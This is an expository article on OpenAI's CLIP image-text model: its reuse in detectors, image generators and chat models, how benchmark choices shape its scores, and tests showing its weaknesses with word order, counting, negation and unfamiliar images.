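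Detection and segmentation need more than the single embedding CLIP gives for a whole picture. A detector draws a box around each object, and a segmentation program assigns every pixel to an object or a surface. Radford and colleagues say they did not design CLIP for either task, and *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) notes that its performance drops significantly on both. The paper lists three remedies from other groups: training CLIP to match text with regions of a picture, training it to match text with individual pixels, and adding a small decoder that turns its output into a map. Dong and colleagues also mention MaskCLIP, which alters the image encoder's structure and needs no labelled data. CLIP's main contribution to these systems is the vocabulary. Older detectors had a fixed list of categories, but a system that compares regions with text embeddings can look for whatever a user types.

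### Uses inside larger systems

Image generators have reused CLIP's text encoder. *Stable Diffusion*, the documentation for the first version of that generator, describes a frozen CLIP text encoder with 123 million parameters, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a second network with 860 million parameters, which uses those numbers to make the picture. The developers trained the second network on pictures from LAION-5B, which had been filtered with CLIP, so CLIP was used both to filter the training data and to interpret prompts.

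Developers have since replaced CLIP as the text encoder or combined it with other models. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use it alongside T5, a Google language model that handles complicated sentences better (*oboro*, 2025). The newest generators often encode text with a large language model. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained the same generator with various text encoders and found that a recent CLIP-style model did worse than T5Gemma, another Google model. Using both raised the score on a test of following detailed prompts from 84.7 to 85.7, but the paper notes that the gain may have come from the extra parameters and longer input rather than from anything particular to CLIP.

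Chat models that accept pictures have often reused CLIP's image encoder. *MGCR-Net* (2025) describes how LLaVA, an early example, joins the encoder to Vicuna, a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a series of embeddings, a small connecting layer converts them into the format that Vicuna uses for words, and Vicuna writes the reply. LLaVA's developers had to train the connecting layer, and they trained Vicuna further on conversations about pictures.

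The table sets out who supplies what in each case.

| Use | What CLIP supplies | What somebody else adds | What does the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | Both encoders and the similarity score | A list of classes and the wording of the sentences | CLIP unchanged |
| Image search | Embeddings of the pictures and of the query | The collection, stored embeddings and a ranking program | CLIP unchanged, with a search index |
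| Filtering of training data | A score for each picture and its caption | The web data and a minimum score | CLIP unchanged, with a filtering program |
| Linear probe | Frozen image features | Labelled examples and a fitted classifier (10,250 numbers for ten classes) | CLIP's image encoder with the new classifier |
| Fine-tuning | Starting parameters | Labelled examples and further training | A new model derived from CLIP |
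| Detection and segmentation with free-text labels | Image features and embeddings of the labels | Usually extra layers and training on regions or pixels, sometimes only a change to the network | A detector or segmenter built on CLIP |
| Text encoder for an image generator | Embeddings of the prompt | A much larger image-making network and its training | The generator |
| Visual front end for a chat model | Embeddings of the picture | A language model, a connecting layer and training on conversations | The chat model |

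### Whose range is it?

Three of the eight uses (zero-shot classification, image search and data filtering) run CLIP as OpenAI released it, and all three compare an image with a text in the same way. Nearly all of the other five required training new parameters, and three of those use only one of CLIP's two encoders. Linear probes and chat models like LLaVA use the image encoder, and Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder.

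Much of the range that people attribute to CLIP therefore belongs to a family of systems built on it. The *‘CLIP’ directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists well over a hundred papers and projects, including work on robot manipulation, speech, video summaries, sketching and guessing where a photograph was taken. One of the most popular versions of CLIP, OpenAI's small *clip-vit-base-patch32*, was downloaded 23.7 million times in a month in the summer of 2026, although its page describes CLIP as a research output and lists any deployed use as out of scope. As with the fine-tuned copies of BERT, no member of the family can do all the others' jobs. Stable Diffusion, for example, can't answer questions about a photograph, and LLaVA can't generate images.

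A classifier with 10,250 fitted numbers could not learn to recognise animals from raw pixels. If a probe of that size works well on CLIP, most of the information it uses must have come from pretraining, as with BERT. But CLIP cannot turn that information into a drawing or a reply without additions, and a claim about what CLIP can do has to be about the tasks it completes.

Zero-shot classification also depends on an addition, because the user has to write the list of classes. But that list is more like a question than a piece of machinery. When we ask a person whether a bird is a heron or a stork, we also supply the options, and we would still credit her with the answer. The distinction between a question and added machinery is less clear when a researcher tries 80 templates or has GPT-3 describe each class. If he uses labelled pictures to choose the wording, those pictures have helped to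 adapt the system, even though CLIP's parameters have not changed.

CLIP by itself can therefore do only tasks that a user can express as a comparison between a picture and some sentences, but these cover a wide range. OpenAI tested it on tasks including recognising dishes of food, types of aircraft, textures, house numbers and human actions. An ImageNet classifier from 2015 would have needed a new output layer and labelled examples for each.

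## Measuring how many tasks CLIP can do

CLIP gives an answer for any list of labels, however unsuitable, so there is no limit to the tasks it can attempt. To find out how many it performs acceptably, researchers run it on datasets of pictures whose correct labels they already know. They have to make six choices:

1. which datasets to test on
2. how much adaptation to allow, known as the protocol
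3. how to word the labels
4. how to score the answers
5. what to compare the scores with
6. how to combine the scores into a summary

### What each choice changes

The choice of datasets can decide which model looks better. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford and colleagues fitted linear probes to their best CLIP model and to the strongest image classifier they tested, a large EfficientNet. CLIP led by an average of 2.6 points on 12 datasets from an earlier study, and by 5 points on a wider collection of 27 that added tasks such as reading text and recognising actions. Two other models, SimCLRv2 and BiT-M, ranked in the opposite order on the two collections.

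*ProCLIP* (2025), which describes a way to give CLIP a better text encoder, averages zero-shot accuracy over eleven of those 27 datasets. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model has a mean accuracy of 76.7% on the eleven and 66.8% on all 27. The shorter list leaves out satellite pictures, tumours, traffic signs and counting, where CLIP is weak.

Which model does better can also depend on the kind of task. *ProCLIP* reports results for Long-CLIP, which accepts longer texts, and LLM2CLIP, which replaces CLIP's text encoder with a language model. When the task was to find the right caption for a picture, LLM2CLIP's top-ranked caption was correct 85.8% of the time on average, compared with 75.2% for Long-CLIP. But Long-CLIP did better in zero-shot classification, scoring 74.5% to LLM2CLIP's 57.5%.

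Four protocols are common: zero-shot classification, few-shot tests, linear probes and fine-tuning. A few-shot test is a linear probe fitted to a handful of labelled pictures per class instead of the full training set. More adaptation usually raises the score, but more of that score is then due to the labelled examples. Radford and colleagues avoided fine-tuning because it can make up for weaknesses in the pretrained model and so hide them. Fine-tuning would also have been hard to do fairly for 66 models on 27 datasets, which already required tuning 1,782 linear probes.

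*LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three ways of training the same network on images and captions. CLIP and SigLIP, a later variant, train the model to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, while the third method uses only matching pairs. After training on a large dataset, the first two did better at zero-shot classification, but all three scored about the same on linear probes. After training on a smaller dataset, their linear probes scored between 31.83% and 31.91% on ImageNet. A developer who only needs the image encoder therefore has little reason to prefer one of these methods, but one who wants to sort pictures by typing in category names has reason to choose CLIP or SigLIP.

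A model can score higher on one dataset without improving on similar ones. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4% with a linear probe, a classifier fitted to the model's features. But average accuracy fell slightly on seven other datasets that show similar objects in different styles or settings. They don't know why, though the classifier may have learned peculiarities of ImageNet's photographs.

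The researcher also has to choose the wording of the labels without looking at the answers. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical course text, warns against choosing templates by their performance on the final test and then calling the result unbiased. This is tempting because wording can affect scores a lot. Over 36 datasets, Radford and colleagues gained about as much from better wording and averaging over several wordings as from a model with four times the compute. It helped to put the words in quotation marks for pictures of text, and to write "a satellite photo of" for satellite pictures. Two datasets, of flowers and of German traffic signs, had numbered classes without names, so the team had to supply the names before CLIP could attempt them.

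CLIP's score on a task depends on how accuracy is measured. On ImageNet, the best CLIP model's first choice is right 76.2% of the time, but the right label is among its first five choices 95% of the time. For some datasets, the score is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

For search and filtering there is a further complication, which *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) sets out. Suppose a user searches for "heron", and the correct picture gets a similarity of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.25. In a search for "stork", the correct picture gets 0.22 and a wrong one 0.18. Each search puts the correct picture first, so a metric that treats searches separately gives full marks. But a program that keeps every picture above one fixed minimum, as data filters do, would have to accept the wrong heron in order to keep the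 correct stork. Global average precision puts all four scores in a single list. At each correct picture it takes the share of correct pictures so far, and then averages those shares:

(1/1 + 2/3) / 2 ≈ 0.83

A score also needs a comparison. Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds without any examples. The people averaged 54%, while CLIP scored 93.5%. The researchers say, though, that non-experts would be reliable at recognizing traffic signs or counting objects, and that CLIP is not.

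Averaging a model's scores across datasets lets strong results make up for weak ones, so a model can have a good average and still do poorly on some tasks. Counting the datasets on which it scores above a threshold measures more directly how many tasks it can do, though the count depends on the threshold.

### The 2021 evaluation

The 27 datasets each have between two and 1,000 classes. Several show everyday objects, and others each cover a narrow field such as car models, aircraft, food or flowers. The rest include video clips of actions, facial expressions, handwritten digits, slides of lymph node tissue, hateful memes, and sentences from film reviews turned into images.

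For their main comparison, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using all of each dataset's labelled training pictures. CLIP used none of those pictures and did better on 16 of the 27 datasets. It led by more than 20 points on car models and food, and by 14.5 points on Kinetics700, a set of video clips of human actions. The researchers suggest that captions taught it about verbs, whereas ImageNet's labels are nearly all names of objects. CLIP trailed by more than 10 points on flowers and aircraft.

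ResNet-50 is a modest baseline. The best systems of 2021 did much better on most of these datasets, and the CLIP team estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need about 1,000 times more compute to match them.

CLIP's best-known result was on ImageNet, where the largest model's zero-shot accuracy of 76.2% matched that of the original ResNet-50, which had been trained on 1.28 million labelled photographs. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with an earlier zero-shot system, Visual N-Grams, which had reached 11.5%. They note that CLIP had ten times as much training data as Visual N-Grams and used nearly 100 times as much compute for each prediction, so the comparison was not like for like.

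The CLIP paper also estimates how many labelled images per class a classifier needs to match CLIP's zero-shot score, the score it gets from class names alone. It trains classifiers on CLIP's own image features with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples per class and with the full training set. Across datasets, the median needed was 5.4 examples per class and the mean was 20.8. ImageNet needed 16 per class, or 16,000 labelled photographs for its thousand classes. One dataset needed 184 per class, while on flowers and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a classifier trained on one example per class beat zero-shot CLIP.

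On average, a classifier fitted to one or two pictures per class did worse than zero-shot CLIP, because it ignores the class names and has to guess from those pictures what each class is. In the pet experiment, by contrast, people's accuracy rose from 54% to 76% after they saw one picture of each breed, and nearly all of the gain came on pictures they had been unsure about.

The table gives scores for ViT-L/14 on ten of the datasets. (The 76.2% on ImageNet is from a version that takes larger images.) The last two columns use the same image encoder.

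| Dataset | Task | Random guessing | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 10 kinds of everyday object | 10% | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 breeds of cat and dog | 2.7% | 93.5% | 95.1% |
| Flowers102 | 102 kinds of flower | 1.0% | 78.7% | 99.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 0.1% | 75.3% | 83.9% |
| EuroSAT | 10 types of land in satellite pictures | 10% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
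| PatchCamelyon | whether tissue contains a tumour | 50% | 58.8% | 85.8% |
| GTSRB | 43 German traffic signs | 2.3% | 50.3% | 92.5% |
| Country211 | the country where someone took the photograph | 0.5% | 32.7% | 42.9% |
| CLEVR Counts | the number of objects, from 8 options | 12.5% | 24.3% | 57.8% |
| KITTI | distance to the nearest car, from 4 options | 25% | 23.1% | 64.7% |

Across all 27 datasets, the zero-shot scores average 66.8%, with a standard deviation of about 21 points. They range from 23.1% on KITTI, which is worse than guessing, to 99.3% on STL-10.

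The average treats 58.8% on tumours as a much better result than 32.7% on countries. But there are only two possible answers about a tumour and 211 possible countries. A fairer comparison measures how far the model gets from guessing towards a perfect score, where *g* is the score for random guessing:

(score − g) / (100 − g)

This gives about 18% for tumours and 32% for countries, so CLIP is much better at recognising countries than the raw numbers suggest.

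The number of tasks CLIP can do depends on the accuracy required. It scores at least 90% on five of the 27 datasets, at least 75% on twelve, and at least 50% on twenty-two, though random guessing would also score about 50% on three of those twenty-two. The required accuracy should depend on how serious an error would be. Labelling pictures in a photo album, for example, can tolerate many errors.

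The linear probes average 84.2%, more than 17 points above the zero-shot scores, and on satellite pictures the gap is 38 points. CLIP's image features therefore contain most of what a classifier needs to tell a forest from a motorway, but comparing them with typed names does not extract it. Whether CLIP "can do" satellite pictures depends on whether the user has labelled examples to fit a classifier. But even the linear probe does poorly on counting and distance.

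Radford and colleagues caution that a zero-shot test may not be a meaningful way to measure performance on the tumour task, because hardly anyone without medical training could do the task from a description either.

### What the CLIP team doubted about its own test

Radford and colleagues describe their collection of 27 datasets as "somewhat haphazardly assembled" and "undeniably co-adapted with the development and capabilities of CLIP". They also admit that, while developing CLIP, they repeatedly checked its performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of labelled examples. Someone with a new task would have no such examples and should probably expect somewhat lower scores than those published, because the labels influenced the team's decisions even though CLIP was not trained on them. The team recommends building a new benchmark to test broad zero-shot ability.

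CLIP's scores could also have been inflated if test images were among the 400 million in its training data. The team searched for duplicates in 35 datasets and found none in nine of them. The median overlap was 2.2%. The highest was 21.5%, in the dataset of photographs labeled by country, but it raised accuracy there by only 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the captions seldom mentioned the country. The largest gain on any dataset was 0.6 points. The team acknowledges that its detector could have missed some copies, but copying doesn't seem to explain much of CLIP's performance.

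These benchmarks don't test CLIP in the settings where people will use it. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) argue that common evaluations miss important problems because users can define their own classes, and the model's biases change with those classes. They want judgments of which model is "better" to consider downstream effects as well as accuracy. The original CLIP paper gives the example of a user who asks the model to pick out shoplifters in pictures from a department store. CLIP would return an answer, but its scores on pets or flowers don't measure how often it would wrongly label a customer a shoplifter.

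The team's tests on FairFace, a set of face photographs, show how uneven such results can be. When zero-shot CLIP sorted faces into the dataset's racial categories, it was right for 58.3% of the faces labelled "White" and 91.3% of the others. A linear probe on the same model scored about 93% on both groups. Anyone planning to use CLIP on faces would have to test it this way on their own pictures and labels.

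### Later test suites

Google researchers released VTAB, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, in 2019, before CLIP. It has 19 tasks and allows a model 1,000 labelled examples for each. Radford and colleagues used several of its datasets to test CLIP. A group led by Microsoft researchers released ELEVATER in 2022, with 20 datasets for image classification and 35 for object detection. It tests each model with varying amounts of labelled data and varying numbers of fitted parameters, so the results also reflect how much data and fitting a model needs to adapt to a task.

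The non-profit LAION publishes a program that runs CLIP-type models through a standard set of tests. Researchers were still using it in late 2026, for instance in *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning*. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (2025) extended it to audio and video, and took its classification prompts from another research group. Sharing a program removes many accidental differences in how papers test models, but two groups that use it with different prompts can still get different scores.

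*UniBench* (Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of these suites. It tested 59 openly available models on 53 benchmarks, grouped into seven types that include object recognition, robustness, reasoning, and relations between objects. The models had between 38 million and 4.3 billion parameters and were trained on between 13 million and 12.8 billion samples.

On several benchmarks, the median model barely beat guessing. Four of these were already in the 2021 collection: counting objects, detecting tumours, estimating the distance to a car, and classifying film reviews rendered as images. Larger models built over the next three years had not fixed these weaknesses.

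Al-Tahan and colleagues tested the effects of training data and model size separately. When they trained one network design on a thousand times more data, scores rose considerably on most types of benchmark but barely changed on reasoning and relations. When they kept the data fixed and increased the model from 86 million parameters to a billion, scores improved by 3.4% on reasoning and relations and by 17.4% on the other types.

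Other changes helped more. NegCLIP, which its developers trained to reject deliberately altered captions, scored highest on relations with only 86 million parameters, ahead of a model fifty times its size. Data quality also mattered more than quantity. The best models overall had generally trained on about two billion strictly filtered samples, although some others had seen more than six times as many. The data's source can also affect which abilities improve. According to *MultiHaystack* (2026), research on OpenCLIP found that larger models gained more at matching pictures with captions when trained on LAION's data, and more at classification when trained on OpenAI's.

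The full suite takes more than two hours per model on a fast processor, so Al-Tahan and colleagues also produced a short version of seven benchmarks that runs in five minutes. They did not use ImageNet alone because on 18 of the 53 benchmarks, success had little or no correlation with success on ImageNet, or even a negative one. Instead, they chose the benchmark in each group whose results correlated best with those of the others. This works well for object recognition, where ImageNet has a correlation of 0.82 with the rest of its group (1 would be perfect agreement), but for spatial reasoning the best benchmark reaches only 0.29. The short version can therefore show fairly well whether a new model recognises objects, but it reveals little about whether the model can judge positions.

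UniBench's overall score also depends on how its datasets are weighted. The score is the mean of seven group averages, so texture, a group with one dataset, counts as much as object recognition, which has 23. But changing the weights doesn't necessarily change the ranking. When the team rescaled each score by a small CLIP model's score on the same benchmark, every model's total fell and their order stayed the same.

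### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer CLIP-style encoders are better than the original at naming objects. SigLIP replaced CLIP's loss with one that scores each image-text pair separately, and SigLIP 2 added training tasks such as predicting hidden parts of an image (*The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches about 87% accuracy on ImageNet without labelled examples, compared with 76.2% for the best CLIP model of 2021. *FG-CLIP 2* (2025) presents a bilingual model that performs about as well as SigLIP 2 on ImageNet and beats Meta CLIP 2.

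Performance is still uneven. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports a small SigLIP model's scores on eleven standard datasets. They average 79.0% but range from 43.8% to 94.1%.

Since 2023 users have also been able to give a chat model a picture and ask what it shows, but chat models were poor at this at first. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) tested ten of them, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3, and found them well behind CLIP. The LLaVA models in that test used CLIP's own image encoder, so in principle they should have been able to match it. Al-Tahan and colleagues found the same weakness in a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which scored 36% on object recognition in their suite, compared with an average of 55% for the 59 CLIP-type models.

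Part of the gap, however, came from how researchers ran the tests. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested GPT-4o on the same 625 ImageNet pictures in several ways. It scored 99.6% when choosing between the right answer and three random wrong ones, 90.7% when the wrong answers were chosen to be easily confused with the right one, and 74.7% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names. The 99.6% is not comparable with CLIP's 76.2%, because CLIP chose among 1,000 classes rather than four.

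Chat models also give answers that aren't on the list. LLaVA-OneVision, a later member of the family, did so for 26.8% of the pictures, and earlier studies had marked all such answers wrong. When Kisel and colleagues used a program to match each of these answers to the nearest class name, the model's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 52.7%. CLIP can't give an answer that isn't on the list because it only scores the labels it receives.

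Then there are the labels themselves. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, checked all 50,000 of ImageNet's standard test pictures with a team of trained annotators. About 12% had a wrong label, a third showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The new labels accept any correct object in the picture, and they helped some kinds of model much more than others:

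| Model | Type | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | chat model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | chat model | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | CLIP-type encoder | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 | classifier trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |

EVA-02 gained almost nothing, probably because it had learned to reproduce some of ImageNet's mistakes along with its correct labels.

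GPT-5.4 is still 11 points behind SigLIP 2 on the corrected labels. The chat models had to answer without a class list, which may account for some of the difference. In the earlier study by Kisel and colleagues, providing the list and matching answers outside it to the nearest class raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 5 points, though a similar change lowered Qwen3-VL's by 2. OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so the gap may have narrowed. As of mid-2026, though, a specialised encoder with far fewer abilities than a chat model was better at naming objects from a fixed list.

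The ranking of CLIP-type models and chat models can change on less familiar material. *Benchmarking Vision-Language and Multimodal Large Language Models in Zero-shot and Few-shot Scenarios* (2025) reports tests in which models had to recognise the saint or subject in Christian art. On one collection, the chat models scored between 82% and 90% and beat every CLIP-type model. On another, a small version of GPT-4o scored below a baseline of 44%.

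All these comparisons test CLIP on what it does best, choosing a label from a list. *PACE* (2026) reports scores for the ViT-L version of CLIP on 36 datasets covering four kinds of task. This version scored 53.0% on retrieval, 51.8% on grounding (linking a phrase to part of a picture) and 42.8% on classification, but 9.1% on answering questions about pictures, which people ask chat models to do every day.

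## Finding where CLIP's abilities end

Most of the datasets behind CLIP's average scores test whether it can name what a picture shows. To find where its competence stops, researchers instead change one thing, such as the order of the words or the number of objects, keep nearly everything else the same, and see whether accuracy falls. Such tests are hard to build well, and later researchers found serious faults in several of them.

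### Word order and relations

"A tree in a shopping cart" and "a shopping cart in a tree" use the same words but describe different scenes. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a test made of 400 such pairs of captions, each with identical words in a different order, and a photograph for each caption. Four experts chose the photographs from Getty Images. A program that registers only which words a caption contains can't solve the test.

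The test has three scores. A model gets the text score on a case if it picks the right caption for each of the two pictures, the image score if it picks the right picture for each of the two captions, and the group score if it does both. Random guessing would get 25% on text, 25% on image and 16.7% on group. Crowd workers, who judged one picture and one caption at a time, got 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%. CLIP's ViT-B/32 version got 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%.

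It seems odd that a model could do worse than chance, but the arithmetic explains it. Write *s₁₁* for the similarity of picture 1 to its own caption and *s₁₂* for its similarity to the other caption. Likewise, *s₂₂* and *s₂₁* are the similarities of picture 2 to its own caption and to the other one. Apart from their average, three quantities describe these four numbers:

m = (s₁₁ + s₂₂ − s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 4, the lead of the right pairings over the wrong ones

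p = (s₁₁ + s₁₂ − s₂₁ − s₂₂) / 4, the lead of picture 1 over picture 2, whatever the caption

q = (s₁₁ + s₂₁ − s₁₂ − s₂₂) / 4, the lead of caption 1 over caption 2, whatever the picture

A model gets the text score when *m* is greater than the absolute value of *q*, and the image score when *m* is greater than the absolute value of *p*. If the four similarities were noise, *m* would have the largest absolute value of the three a third of the time and would be positive half the time. The chance of getting both scores, and therefore the group score, is 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six.

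Suppose the tree-in-cart photograph scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, while the cart-in-tree photograph scores 0.26 with its own and 0.25 with the other. Each photograph gets the right caption, so the model earns the text score. But the first photograph scores higher with both captions, because *p* (0.02) is larger than *m* (0.005). CLIP's image score on Winoground is a third of its text score, so this is probably its usual mistake. When both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background, CLIP's group score was 0%, compared with 91.3% for humans.

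Winoground tests more than word order. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), a later analysis found that 19.5% of Winoground's cases need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. With only 400 cases, the benchmark is also too small to show reliably which kinds of relation a model gets wrong.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, built a much larger test called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. In one part, the model is given an image of a horse eating grass and chooses between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another, the two captions swap the objects' properties, as in "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky". CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time on relations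 and 62% on properties; guessing would give 50%.

They also shuffled the words of every caption in two standard tests of matching pictures to captions. Most of the models they tried, including CLIP, lost little accuracy. The same happened when they cut each picture into nine squares and rearranged them. They therefore compare the models to a "bag of words", which records the words in a text but not their order.

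CLIP's training makes this unsurprising. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 captions, but a batch would rarely contain both "a horse eating grass" and "grass eating a horse". If no other caption in the batch mentions a horse and grass, those two words are enough to find the right picture, and the loss barely rewards the encoders for recording which one was eating.

### Tests that a blind program could pass

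In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that a program could reject some wrong captions in ARO and similar tests without seeing the picture, such as a caption that says grass is eating a horse. They tried two programs that read only the captions, one judging whether a sentence was plausible and the other whether it was grammatical. On nine of ten existing test tasks, these programs beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

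Their replacement, also called SugarCrepe, has 7,512 cases. ChatGPT wrote sensible, fluent wrong captions, and people removed any that happened to fit the picture. The team then discarded cases until neither blind program scored above 50%, so plausibility and grammar do not help a blind program choose the right caption.

Some of the original criticism still holds. When the wrong caption replaced an object with a different one, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model was right 94% of the time. Accuracy was 65% when the wrong caption replaced a relation, 60% when it swapped two objects in the picture, and 62% when it swapped their properties. People scored between 97% and 100% on all of these. A LAION model with six times as many parameters reached 75% on swapped properties but only 62% on swapped objects. These results support the claim that CLIP is weak at word order, although ARO alone would not have been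 enough to show it.

In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) raised a different objection, that a model may tell the two pictures of a pair apart by the background. In Winoground and several similar tests, about 97% of the pixels differ between the two pictures. Delisle and Perona used an image generator to make 80 scenes and about 22 edited copies of each, with a single change per copy, such as a red tin turned blue. Each edit changes about 8% of the pixels on average, and one of the two researchers checked every pair.

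Under Winoground's group rule, all 22 of the CLIP-style two-encoder models tested scored below the 16.7% expected from guessing. The best, a version of SigLIP 2, got 13.9%, although it had scored 49.5% on an earlier test with separately generated pictures. When the edit changed the colour of one object, the models scored between 17% and 52%. When it swapped the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less. The models can detect that a scene contains red and blue, but they mostly can't tell which object is which colour.

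Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the models systematically favour the wrong pairing doesn't follow from the very low scores on swaps. By the arithmetic above, a model also scores close to zero if it has a weak but correct signal and a slightly stronger bias towards one picture or one caption. One would expect a weak signal when the two pictures are nearly identical and the two captions are made of the same words.

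The table compares the results of one small CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on these tests.

| Test | Guessing | People | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, group score | 16.7% | 85.5% | 8.0% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | not given | 63% |
| ARO, properties | 50% | not given | 62% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced object | 50% | 100% | 90.9% |
| SugarCrepe, replaced relation | 50% | 97% | 69.2% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped objects | 50% | 99% | 61.4% |
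| SugarCrepe, swapped properties | 50% | 100% | 64.0% |
| CompoSET, group score | 16.7% | not given | 4.4% |

An average can also hide a fixed bias. Delisle and Perona mention What's Up, a test of spatial words, on which the same CLIP model recognised "on" correctly 92.2% of the time and "under" only 22.3%. The model is more accurately described as nearly always answering "on", though its average of about 57% across the two words looks slightly better than guessing.

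### Counting, negation and written text

Counting was already one of CLIP's weakest results in 2021. CompoSET tests it more tightly by pairing two pictures of the same scene that show a different number of one item. Edits of quantity and position were among those the 22 models failed worst. Part of the problem is in how CLIP compares images with text. In 2021 a linear probe on the same image features scored more than twice as high on counting as typed labels, so the features contain more information about number than the typed labels retrieve.

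Negation is difficult to test fairly. In older tests, researchers made a wrong caption by inserting "no" or "not" into a right one, so a model can pass by always rejecting the caption with the added word. Hsieh and colleagues trained a CLIP model on captions of this kind, and its accuracy on the matching test rose from 77% to 99.5%. On SugarCrepe's cases with an added object or property, the same model did no better than one given ordinary extra training. It had probably learned to avoid captions containing "not". Hsieh and colleagues left negation out of SugarCrepe because they saw no way to remove this clue.

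The argument that CLIP handles negation poorly is mostly indirect. "A street with no cars" shares nearly all its words with "a street with cars", and people rarely write captions about what a photo doesn't show. A model that mostly matches words would give both captions a high score for a photo of a street full of cars.

Writing inside the picture can also mislead CLIP. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as those on a shop sign or a book cover, so reading is useful for the training task. Reading also lets CLIP handle pictures of printed sentences at all. But CLIP gives a single score for "this shows an iPod" and "this has the word iPod on it", so a user can't tell which of the two produced it.

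### Unfamiliar pictures and fine distinctions

CLIP can also fail when the question is simple but the pictures are of a kind that few people post online. In a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, *Page image classification for content-specific data processing*, Lutsai (2025) tried to sort scanned pages from the archives of Czech archaeologists. The categories separated drawings, photographs, tables and text, and distinguished handwritten from typed and printed text. She tried four CLIP models with nine sets of category descriptions, some written by hand and some by chatbots. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 35.69%, and the best combinations reached only about 50%. A random forest, a much older method, scored 75% when trained on simple measurements of each page.

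After fine-tuning on labelled pages, the best CLIP model reached 99.14% accuracy on 5,449 test pages. The image encoder could therefore learn the distinctions easily, and the zero-shot failure is weak evidence about whether CLIP is a good starting point. But RegNetY, an image-only network, reached 99.16% after the same kind of training. Once an archive has labelled pages, CLIP's link to language gives no advantage on this task, and the accuracy depends as much on the labels as on the pretraining.

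Medical images show a similar pattern. On the 2021 tumour task, CLIP needed a probe fitted to labelled slides to do much better than guessing. Microsoft researchers later trained a CLIP-type model, BiomedCLIP, on 15 million figures and captions from biomedical articles, and it did better than general-purpose CLIP models on medical tasks. CLIP's training method therefore works for medicine when the training data is medical.

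Language is a similar limit. On its information page for ViT-L/14, OpenAI advises using the model only in English, because the company did not test it or deliberately train it in other languages. Others have since trained multilingual and bilingual versions with the same design. Winoground and CompoSET are also only in English, so their results don't show how these versions handle word order in other languages, such as Czech.

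Fine distinctions within a familiar subject are harder to assess. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that named a class, such as "a photo of a bird", with prompts that only described details, such as "a red beak and striped wings". Accuracy averaged 78.24% with names and 24.31% with descriptions. This comparison somewhat exaggerates CLIP's weakness, since a description may fit several species and so could be hard for a person too.

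A second measurement by Xue and colleagues is more convincing. They changed part of the prompt and measured how much the similarity dropped, on a scale where identical directions score 100. Using the wrong class name lowered it by 5.91 on average. Keeping the right name but adding an absurd detail, as in "a bird with blue wheels", lowered it by only 0.23. For flowers, the wrong details scored slightly higher than the right ones. CLIP responds mainly to the name, which also helps to explain why adding random words to class names can work as well as adding GPT-3's descriptions.

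### What the training data explains

If CLIP depends so much on names, it matters how often each name and its picture appeared together in training. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tasks, mostly objects but also scenes and actions. For each concept, they counted the training examples in which both the caption and the picture contained it, using an image-tagging program to check the pictures. They did this for CLIP models trained on four public datasets, since OpenAI has never released its own data, and for a number of image generators.

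In every combination of model and dataset, accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its frequency. In other words, multiplying the number of examples by ten adds a fixed number of points. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model recognises a species of bird 30% of the time after 1,000 training examples, and that each tenfold increase adds ten points:

accuracy = 30 + 10 × log₁₀(n / 1,000)

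Suppose a model scores 30% with 1,000 example images, 40% with 10,000, 50% with 100,000 and 60% with a million. The first ten-point gain takes 9,000 extra images, and the third takes 900,000. The actual slope depends on the model and the dataset.

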